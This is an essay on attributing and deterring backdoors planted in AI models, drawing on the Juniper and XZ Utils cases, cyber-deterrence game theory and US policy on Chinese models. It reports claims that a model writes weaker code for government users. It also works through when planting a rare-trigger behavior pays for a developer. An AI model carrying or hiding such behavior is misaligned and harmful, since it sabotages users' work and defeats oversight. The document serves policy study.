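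The comparison showed what had changed, and Cryptography Engineering's *On Juniper backdoor* (2015) dated the change to 2012 but attributed it only to "some unknown party". The code also could not show why Juniper had used Dual_EC in the first place. Green's *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming* (2021) notes that Juniper's public certification documents listed a different algorithm and never mentioned Dual_EC. OODA Loop's *New Discovery Around Juniper Backdoor Raises More Questions About the Company* (January 2016) reported that Juniper was refusing to answer questions. McCallion's *Juniper Networks to ditch alleged NSA eavesdropping code* reported that Juniper promised to replace Dual_EC and said it was still investigating the origin of the unauthorized code.

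Members of Congress later demanded the results. SecurityWeek reported that Juniper replied that it had added Dual_EC at the request of a customer it did not name, and that nobody involved in the decision still worked there.

A fuller account appeared only in September 2021, when Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* attributed the 2012 change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. The article relied on an internal Juniper document and two people involved in the company's investigation. An official and three employees told Bloomberg that the customer was the US Department of Defense, which had tied some contracts to the use of Dual_EC. The department declined to comment. This is good evidence, but most of it comes from unnamed people and a document that the public can't inspect.

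If the account is right, no single party was responsible. The NSA had promoted a generator with a built-in weakness, the Pentagon pressed its supplier Juniper to use it, Juniper agreed despite some of its engineers' concerns, and hackers from another country took it over. Several parties could also be responsible for a hidden behavior in a model, for instance if a developer included a harmless trigger for one customer and an intruder retrained the model to respond to that trigger differently.

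In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should have. He traced the delay to malicious code in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. The affected releases were at most five weeks old.

Volunteers develop XZ Utils in public, so anyone could look up which account had made each change. An account in the name of Jia Tan had contributed useful work for more than two years, gained the trust of the project's maintainer and then published the compromised releases. Researchers identified the account almost at once, but not the person or group behind it. Most of its timestamps fitted a Chinese time zone and a few an Eastern European one, but anyone can fake timestamps by changing a computer's clock.

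| Case | Planted | Discovered | Who was named | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual_EC | By 2006 | 2007 | The NSA, in 2013 | Leaked agency documents |
| Juniper | 2012 | 2015 | APT 5, in 2021 | An internal document and unnamed insiders |
| XZ Utils | 2024 | 2024 | An account, within a day or so | Public code history |

The XZ project had nearly ideal records, and they led to a false name. In the other two cases, outsiders learned who was responsible from people and documents inside the organizations, about six years after the discovery. An AI developer has hundreds of employees who might one day talk, and an intelligence service might intercept their messages much sooner. But a government that learned the truth this way might be unable to publish its evidence without revealing its source. Developers now replace their leading models every few months, so if proof again took six years,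 most customers would have stopped using the model long before learning who planted the behavior.

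## Whether punishment waits for proof

When proof is slow to arrive, deniability protects a developer only from people who wait for proof before acting. Governments have already restricted Chinese models on suspicion, while many companies and individuals kept using them after damaging but inconclusive findings.

### How much proof different audiences need

In the United States, the audiences that could punish a developer apply very different standards.

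| Audience | What it decides | What it usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal court | Whether someone is guilty | Proof beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Civil court | Whether someone owes compensation | A claim that is more likely true than not |
| Regulator | Whether to restrict a product | An unacceptable risk |
| Procurement official | What the government buys | Doubts that the supplier hasn't removed |
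| Company | Which model to build on | Whatever its managers and customers accept |
| Individual user | Which model to try | No fixed standard |

In the earlier invented case of an arbitrary trigger and one exact harmful action, further evidence raised the probability that the developer had planted the behavior from 25% to 87%. A civil court could find against the developer at 87% but not at 25%. A criminal court would probably want more than 87%, as well as evidence against particular people. A negligence claim would not require proof of intent.

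Regulators can act without judging how likely it is that a company is guilty. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department prohibited the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* explains that Russian law compelled the company to cooperate with intelligence services, and that its software had privileged access to customers' computers. The department found the risk unacceptable however well the software performed. A January 2025 rule restricted technology in internet-connected vehicles from any supplier subject to Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

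A developer can't answer such a rule by blaming an accident or poisoned data, because the rule doesn't depend on the developer having done anything. The same reasoning can apply to Chinese AI companies because, as Fedasiuk notes, China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires them to support and assist state intelligence work.

A company choosing a model can also reasonably act on a small probability. If a sabotaged model would cost it 20 times as much as switching to another model, it should switch once the chance of sabotage exceeds 5%, even if it thinks an accident is far more likely. An accidental flaw would also do as much damage as a planted one. If Qwen3-Coder does write weaker code for federal agencies, they have a good reason to avoid it whatever the cause.

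Companies may never see the evidence that would make them switch. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's study says most companies' acceptance tests run each variation of a prompt only once, which would miss any modest effect. Cloud providers don't make up for this. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft's documentation now says it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, and leaves evaluating them to the customer.

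### Officials who acted on suspicion

Booz Allen admitted that it had no proof of intent, but it recommended banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure. It argued that the country should not deploy models "that cannot be proven trustworthy and reliable". This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which would have to show that its model contains no hidden behavior, and no existing test can show that.

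The proposed ban would also cover Kimi K2.5, whose code was no weaker for government users and had the lowest vulnerability score in the study. Booz Allen's other arguments don't depend on guilt either. One is reciprocity, since China has not approved any leading American model for use there. Another is the cost of delay. The United States let the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE gain a foothold, and replacing their equipment has cost billions of dollars and still isn't finished.

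Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, readily accepted the recommendation. When Fox News showed him the report, he said that American companies shouldn't write code with Chinese models and that the government shouldn't buy software from companies that do. In July 2026 he asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models. In his letter, *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026), he warned that backdoors "may be embedded" in the models and that "auditing produces limited assurances".

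Backdoors are hard to prove, and a developer that relies on deniability expects that difficulty to protect it. Cotton treats the same difficulty as a reason to ban the model. He also wrote that a ban would send a "demand signal for American alternatives", so he might still support one even if a Chinese developer proved its innocence.

Cotton's letter was only one senator's proposal, but some official restrictions were already in force. His letter says the Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called, bars its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek. Fedasiuk lists state-level bans in Virginia, Texas and New York. The Homeland Security order against DeepSeek that became public in October also relied on what the models "may contain". These measures respond only partly to fears of hidden behavior, because DeepSeek's own app and hosted service also send users' data to China.

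Proof would still matter to governments. Just Security supports restrictions but argues that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments, and that a ban based on test results would be more likely to survive a legal challenge. Proof of a backdoor could therefore persuade countries and companies that have not acted on suspicion alone to join in the punishment.

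### Customers who kept using the models

Nobody can count the users of an open-weight model exactly, because people can run it on their own computers. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) gives a baseline from before CrowdStrike published its study in November 2025. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of model downloads from Hugging Face, and American developers for 15.8%. In September, 63% of the new derivatives were built on Chinese models.

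Later figures show no collapse. People were still adding about 200 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, which began after CrowdStrike's study and ended two months after Booz Allen's. According to Cotton's letter, Airbnb runs a customer-service chatbot on Qwen, Cursor based a coding agent on Kimi, and Microsoft was considering DeepSeek for one of its Copilot products.

Other adoption figures are less useful here. Fedasiuk says that the Chinese share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025, but most of that period came before CrowdStrike published. Cotton cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American startups build on Chinese models. Fox News quotes the investor Martin Casado giving an 80% figure in a November 2025 interview, so the estimate may come from one person's impression.

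People may keep using Chinese models without trusting them. The models are cheap, and a customer may believe that testing the code or isolating the model makes it safe enough. A company with no government work may think the findings don't concern it. Others may never have heard of the studies. Adoption might also have grown faster if the studies hadn't been published. Some informed users doubt the evidence. Lukasz Olejnik, who criticized Booz Allen's causal claims, told Fox News that he uses American and Chinese open models every day.

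The figures show that customers did not leave in large numbers over inconclusive findings, at least about modest effects. They can't tell us how customers would react to a confirmed backdoor, whether or not the culprit was known. The best-known claim of a backdoor in a widely used model, that Pliny poisoned DeepSeek R1, is still unconfirmed.

Losing users may also cost the developer less than the download counts suggest, because most of those users pay it nothing. The developer earns money from its own hosted service and sometimes from licenses. Under Moonshot's license for Kimi K3, for example, a company that sells access to AI models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. Losing a few large hosting companies could therefore hurt Moonshot more than losing thousands of individual users.

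### Blame as a political decision

Political scientists have studied similar questions about cyberattacks, whose victims often can't be certain who was responsible. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe attribution as a matter of degree, contrary to the common view that investigators either solve a case or fail. They say that certainty usually falls as investigators move from how an intrusion worked to who ordered it and why. Attributing hidden behavior in a model is also a matter of degree, and certainty falls in the same way.

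Rid and Buchanan also argue that attribution is "what states make of it". Political stakes, and above all the damage done, determine how much effort a government puts into an investigation. If an intrusion causes no obvious damage, its victim may not investigate at all. The chance of attributing a planted behavior therefore depends partly on what is at stake. A small rise in insecure code might interest nobody, whereas sabotage of a weapons system would bring in intelligence agencies with access to intercepted messages and human sources.

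Victims may also stay silent when they do know who was responsible. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, model this as a game between an attacker and a victim. The attacker is either vulnerable to blame, meaning that public blame would hurt it, or not vulnerable. The victim may or may not know which. Blaming a vulnerable attacker gains the victim g, blaming an invulnerable one costs it C, and doing nothing costs it n, for example through public anger. A victim that doesn't know the attacker's type should assign blame if it thinks the probability of vulnerability is higher than

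v* = (C − n) ÷ (g + C)

Suppose g and C are both 10. If the victim loses 2 by staying silent, it should assign blame when it thinks the attacker is more than 40% likely to be vulnerable. If public pressure raises that loss to 8, the threshold falls to 10%. This may help explain why politicians and customers behave differently. An American senator risks little by wrongly accusing a Chinese company and may look weak if he says nothing. A company that has built its product on the model has more to lose by making an accusation.

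In this game, a vulnerable attacker that expects blame holds back only if its loss from blame exceeds its gain from the attack. An invulnerable attacker always attacks. Better attribution alone rarely helps the victim, because it doesn't increase the attacker's loss from blame. Edwards and colleagues leave out cases where the victim knowingly blames an innocent party, but consider honest mistakes. An accident or an attack by somebody else can lead the victim to blame the wrong party, which may then retaliate. China could retaliate against a ban it considered unjustified.

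### Deterrence with several suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a more detailed model with several potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees an ambiguous signal and decides whether to retaliate, and against whom. The defender might miss an attack, blame the wrong attacker, or react to a false alarm. In the case of hidden behavior, the potential attackers would be the developer, outside poisoners and downstream modifiers, and a training artifact would be a false alarm.

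The defender gains y if it retaliates against the guilty party and loses 1 − y if it retaliates against an innocent one. It therefore retaliates when its confidence in a suspect's guilt exceeds 1 − y. If y is 0.25, it has to be more than 75% sure. Retaliation costs an attacker 1, so the attacker compares its gain with the increase in its risk of retaliation. It attacks if

gain > sum over all signals of [P(signal | attack) − P(signal | no attack)] × P(retaliation | signal)

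Because of the subtraction, a punishment the attacker would probably have suffered anyway does not deter it. The model assumes that the attackers know how good the defender's information is, and that the defender retaliates only if it has seen something suspicious.

One result is that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more too. Wolitzky told MIT News that automatically retaliating against Russia and China "gives North Korea and Iran impunity". Similarly, if Western officials blamed Beijing for every hidden behavior in a Chinese model, another country's intelligence service could poison such a model with less fear of punishment.

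Attackers also have more reason to imitate a suspect that is already notorious. Baliga and colleagues cite the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, in which, according to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses. A Chinese developer is an attractive target to frame for the same reason, although planting convincing evidence in its official weights would be hard.

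Honest mistakes can be serious too. In 1998 the US Defense Department at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into its networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Better detection can weaken deterrence if it doesn't also help identify the attacker. In one of the paper's examples, Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it is 76% sure that one kind of signal means an Israeli attack, and certain that another kind means a Saudi attack. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but a third of them look Saudi. Iran is no longer sure enough to retaliate against Saudi Arabia, so Saudi Arabia attacks more often. Some of those attacks look Israeli, so Iran's confidence about Israel falls to 67% and it stops retaliating against either country. A scanner that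 found more triggers without helping identify who planted them could have a similar effect.

Even conclusive evidence can encourage attacks if it is available only some of the time. In another example, a single attacker strikes a quarter of the time, and an ambiguous signal appears after three quarters of attacks and in a quarter of cases without one. The defender then becomes able to find conclusive proof after a quarter of attacks. An ambiguous signal is now weaker evidence of an attack, because a real attack might have left proof, so the defender retaliates less often after seeing one. Solving the paper's equations with the new figures gives an attack rate of one third. Similarly, if investigators sometimes recovered a developer's own poisoned training examples, they might become too trusting of developers whose models had leaked none.

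In this model, deterrence always improves when the defender has fewer false alarms or gets better at detecting attacks it can attribute correctly. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) recommend aggressive retaliation when an attack's origin is clear and restraint when it isn't, in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) find that even unreliable signals about a defender's ability to retaliate can sometimes deter an attacker, in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*.

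### Where the comparison with cyberattacks fails

Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender loses by punishing the innocent. This assumption is doubtful here, because Cotton presents lost business for Chinese developers as an opportunity for American ones. Unlike the defender in the theory, a country-of-origin ban punishes developers even when nobody has found anything suspicious in their models. A customer that changes models is mainly protecting itself, so it may not care who is guilty.

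After a cyberattack, the main question is often who carried it out. With an official checkpoint, the publisher is known, so the dispute is about what the developer knew and intended. The developer also holds the training records, which gives it more control over the evidence than an ordinary hacker trying to hide it.

No single defender decides the punishment, either. Agencies, hosting companies and customers decide separately, so a developer could lose its government business over a finding that hardly affects its other sales. The theory is still useful because it identifies the comparison a developer should make, between what it would lose by planting a behavior and what it would lose by not planting one.

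### A worked example of the developer's choice

Suppose a developer would gain 15 from planting a behavior. There is a 30% chance that somebody discovers it, and after discovery a 20% chance that investigators attribute it to the developer. The developer loses 100 if they do and 10 if they don't. These numbers are invented, in arbitrary units, and assume that an innocent developer would lose nothing. The expected loss is

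0.3 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10) = 8.4

The expected loss is less than the gain, so planting pays. If attribution were certain, the expected loss would be 0.3 × 100 = 30, and the developer would be deterred. Deniability therefore removes most of the threat in this example. But suppose customers and governments punish heavily on discovery alone, so that the developer loses 60 without attribution. The expected loss is then

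0.3 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60) = 20.4

Planting no longer pays, although investigators are no better at establishing blame.

| Chance of discovery | Chance of attribution after discovery | Loss without attribution | Expected loss | Does planting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| 30% | 20% | 10 | 8.4 | Yes |
| 30% | 20% | 60 | 20.4 | No |
| 30% | 100% | Does not arise | 30 | No |
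| 10% | 20% | 60 | 6.8 | Yes |
| 10% | 100% | Does not arise | 10 | Yes |

With a 30% chance of discovery, the developer breaks even if it loses 37.5 when the behavior is discovered but not attributed to it, or if that loss stays at 10 and the chance of attribution rises to about 44%. The last two rows matter for narrow payloads. If a rare trigger cuts the chance of discovery to 10%, the developer expects to gain from planting the behavior even if discovery would certainly lead to attribution. Secrecy protects such a developer, so it has little need to blame accident or outsiders.

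How much a developer loses without attribution depends on its customers. An American developer with large federal contracts could lose most of them as soon as someone found an unexplained backdoor, so 60 might be realistic. A Chinese developer has little direct US government business to lose, and its commercial customers mostly stayed after the inconclusive studies, which suggests a figure closer to 10. But a working backdoor would alarm those customers more than slightly weaker code did.

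### How punishing without proof can weaken deterrence

The example so far might suggest that governments should simply punish on suspicion. That works only if the suspicion depends on what the developer does. Suppose officials distrust a developer because of its nationality, so that it already expects to lose 30 even if it is innocent. Suppose also that it pays the penalty only once, because it can't lose the same market twice. If it plants a behavior and somebody discovers it, the developer loses 68 on average, which replaces the 30 it would have lost anyway. Planting therefore adds only

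0.3 × (68 − 30) = 11.4

A developer that plants the behavior now expects to lose 41.4, up from 20.4, but an innocent developer expects to lose 30. Planting therefore adds only 11.4 to the expected loss, which is less than the gain of 15, so the developer again gains by planting. The subtraction in Baliga and colleagues' formula has the same effect. In this example, deterrence fails once an innocent developer expects to lose more than 18.

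Blanket bans can produce that figure, and so can false accusations. If an innocent developer had a 30% chance of losing 60 because somebody mistook a training artifact for sabotage, its expected loss would be 18. Punishing developers for every strange behavior could therefore weaken deterrence and would also be unfair.

Under Booz Allen's proposed ban, Moonshot would lose access to the same government work as Alibaba, even though Moonshot's model performed much better in the tests. The company would therefore gain nothing in that market by keeping its next model clean.

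But a ban can prevent harm without deterring anyone. If government contractors stop using a model, sabotage aimed at them becomes less valuable. If the ban cut the developer's gain from 15 to 10, the extra expected loss of 11.4 would exceed the gain, and planting the behavior would no longer be worthwhile. How far the gain falls depends on how well the ban works. Just Security warns that code written for a startup may later end up with a defense contractor, and that nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

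### When a government stands behind the developer

The calculation assumes that whoever decides to plant the behavior also suffers the losses. A government could order a company to do it and let the company take the blame. Suppose the government gains 15 and cares about only a third of the company's losses. Even with a 30% chance of discovery and certain attribution, its expected loss is only 10, which is less than its gain. This resembles the invulnerable attacker in Edwards and colleagues' game, which attacks regardless of what the victim does.

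The objection is serious, but few governments would be completely indifferent. Meinhardt and colleagues say that Chinese government support has played a substantial role in developing open-weight models. A government that wants the world to build on its companies' models would lose influence if customers abandoned them. A scandal over one model could also damage other Chinese developers that had no part in it. If the government compensated the company, it would take on the losses.

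Governments can also be vulnerable to blame. Edwards and colleagues suggest that a reported fall in Chinese economic espionage against American companies may be an example. But they interpret Russia's behavior in the 2016 US election as a case where public blame could not hurt the attacker.

Whether the threat of lost sales deters an operation probably depends on what the operation would gain. Slightly weaker code for foreign businesses would be a poor reason to risk a whole industry's exports. Access to military systems just before a war might be worth that risk, and the threat would then deter nobody. Customers would have to limit the harm instead, for instance by restricting what a coding agent can do and checking its code independently.

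The company's interests still matter if it has a choice. Its managers could refuse, delay or ask for protection, though Chinese law makes refusal difficult. Employees could leak the order. A threat to the company's business might therefore make a government's plan harder to carry out, but it can't be expected to stop a determined government that can force the company to cooperate.

### Remedies that shift the burden

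Negligence liability would make a developer pay for failing to take reasonable precautions, even if an outsider planted the behavior or nobody did. In the worked example, a developer no longer gains from planting the behavior once liability adds an average of 27.5 to the loss without attribution. Damages of 55 would add that much if claimants won half their cases. A careful developer would expect to pay little, so negligence liability should weaken deterrence less than a penalty based on nationality.

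In practice, claimants would face several obstacles. They would have to show that a flaw in the model caused their loss, which is difficult when ordinary code contains similar flaws. The licenses for DeepSeek's R1 (MIT) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (Apache 2.0) both disclaim liability as far as the law allows. Claimants who won in an American court might also struggle to collect damages from a company with no American assets.

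One way around the last problem is to hold businesses within reach responsible for the models they distribute. Edwards and colleagues describe a similar approach from 2008, when Israel said it would hold Hamas, which governed Gaza, accountable for rockets fired by another group there. The threat gave Hamas a reason to restrain that group. Fedasiuk wants Congress to extend software liability to the distribution of AI models, but says it is unclear how much responsibility platforms such as Hugging Face should bear. Strict rules could push developers toward platforms in other countries that do no checking.

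Required training records would instead make attribution easier and let a regulator penalize missing records without having to prove sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will produce adequate safeguards, but the security frameworks they propose are voluntary. Fedasiuk would go further and have the Commerce Department require model repositories to document where models came from. Records and liability could reinforce each other. In the example, raising the chance of attribution from 20% to 30% and the loss without attribution from 10 to 30 gives an expected loss of 15.3, just enough to deter.

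Such records would clear innocent developers only if the developers could share them without revealing trade secrets, and the requirement would have to start before training. The requirement could even make denial easier if investigators trusted incomplete records too readily.

Testing could restore some of the reward for good behavior that a blanket ban removes. Just Security proposes that a model of any origin should count as safe if it passes agreed tests. The tests could begin as voluntary guidance from NIST and later become a condition of government contracts, as happened with NIST's rules for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. Kimi's developer could then avoid a penalty brought on by its competitors.

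However, current scanners find some kinds of trigger and miss others, so a pass could not rule out planted behavior. Just Security is therefore too optimistic when it lists the presence of backdoors among the things that testers can measure. Regular testing would also need money, about $60 million a year for CAISI according to Just Security, and officials willing to publish the results. The article's author, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do.
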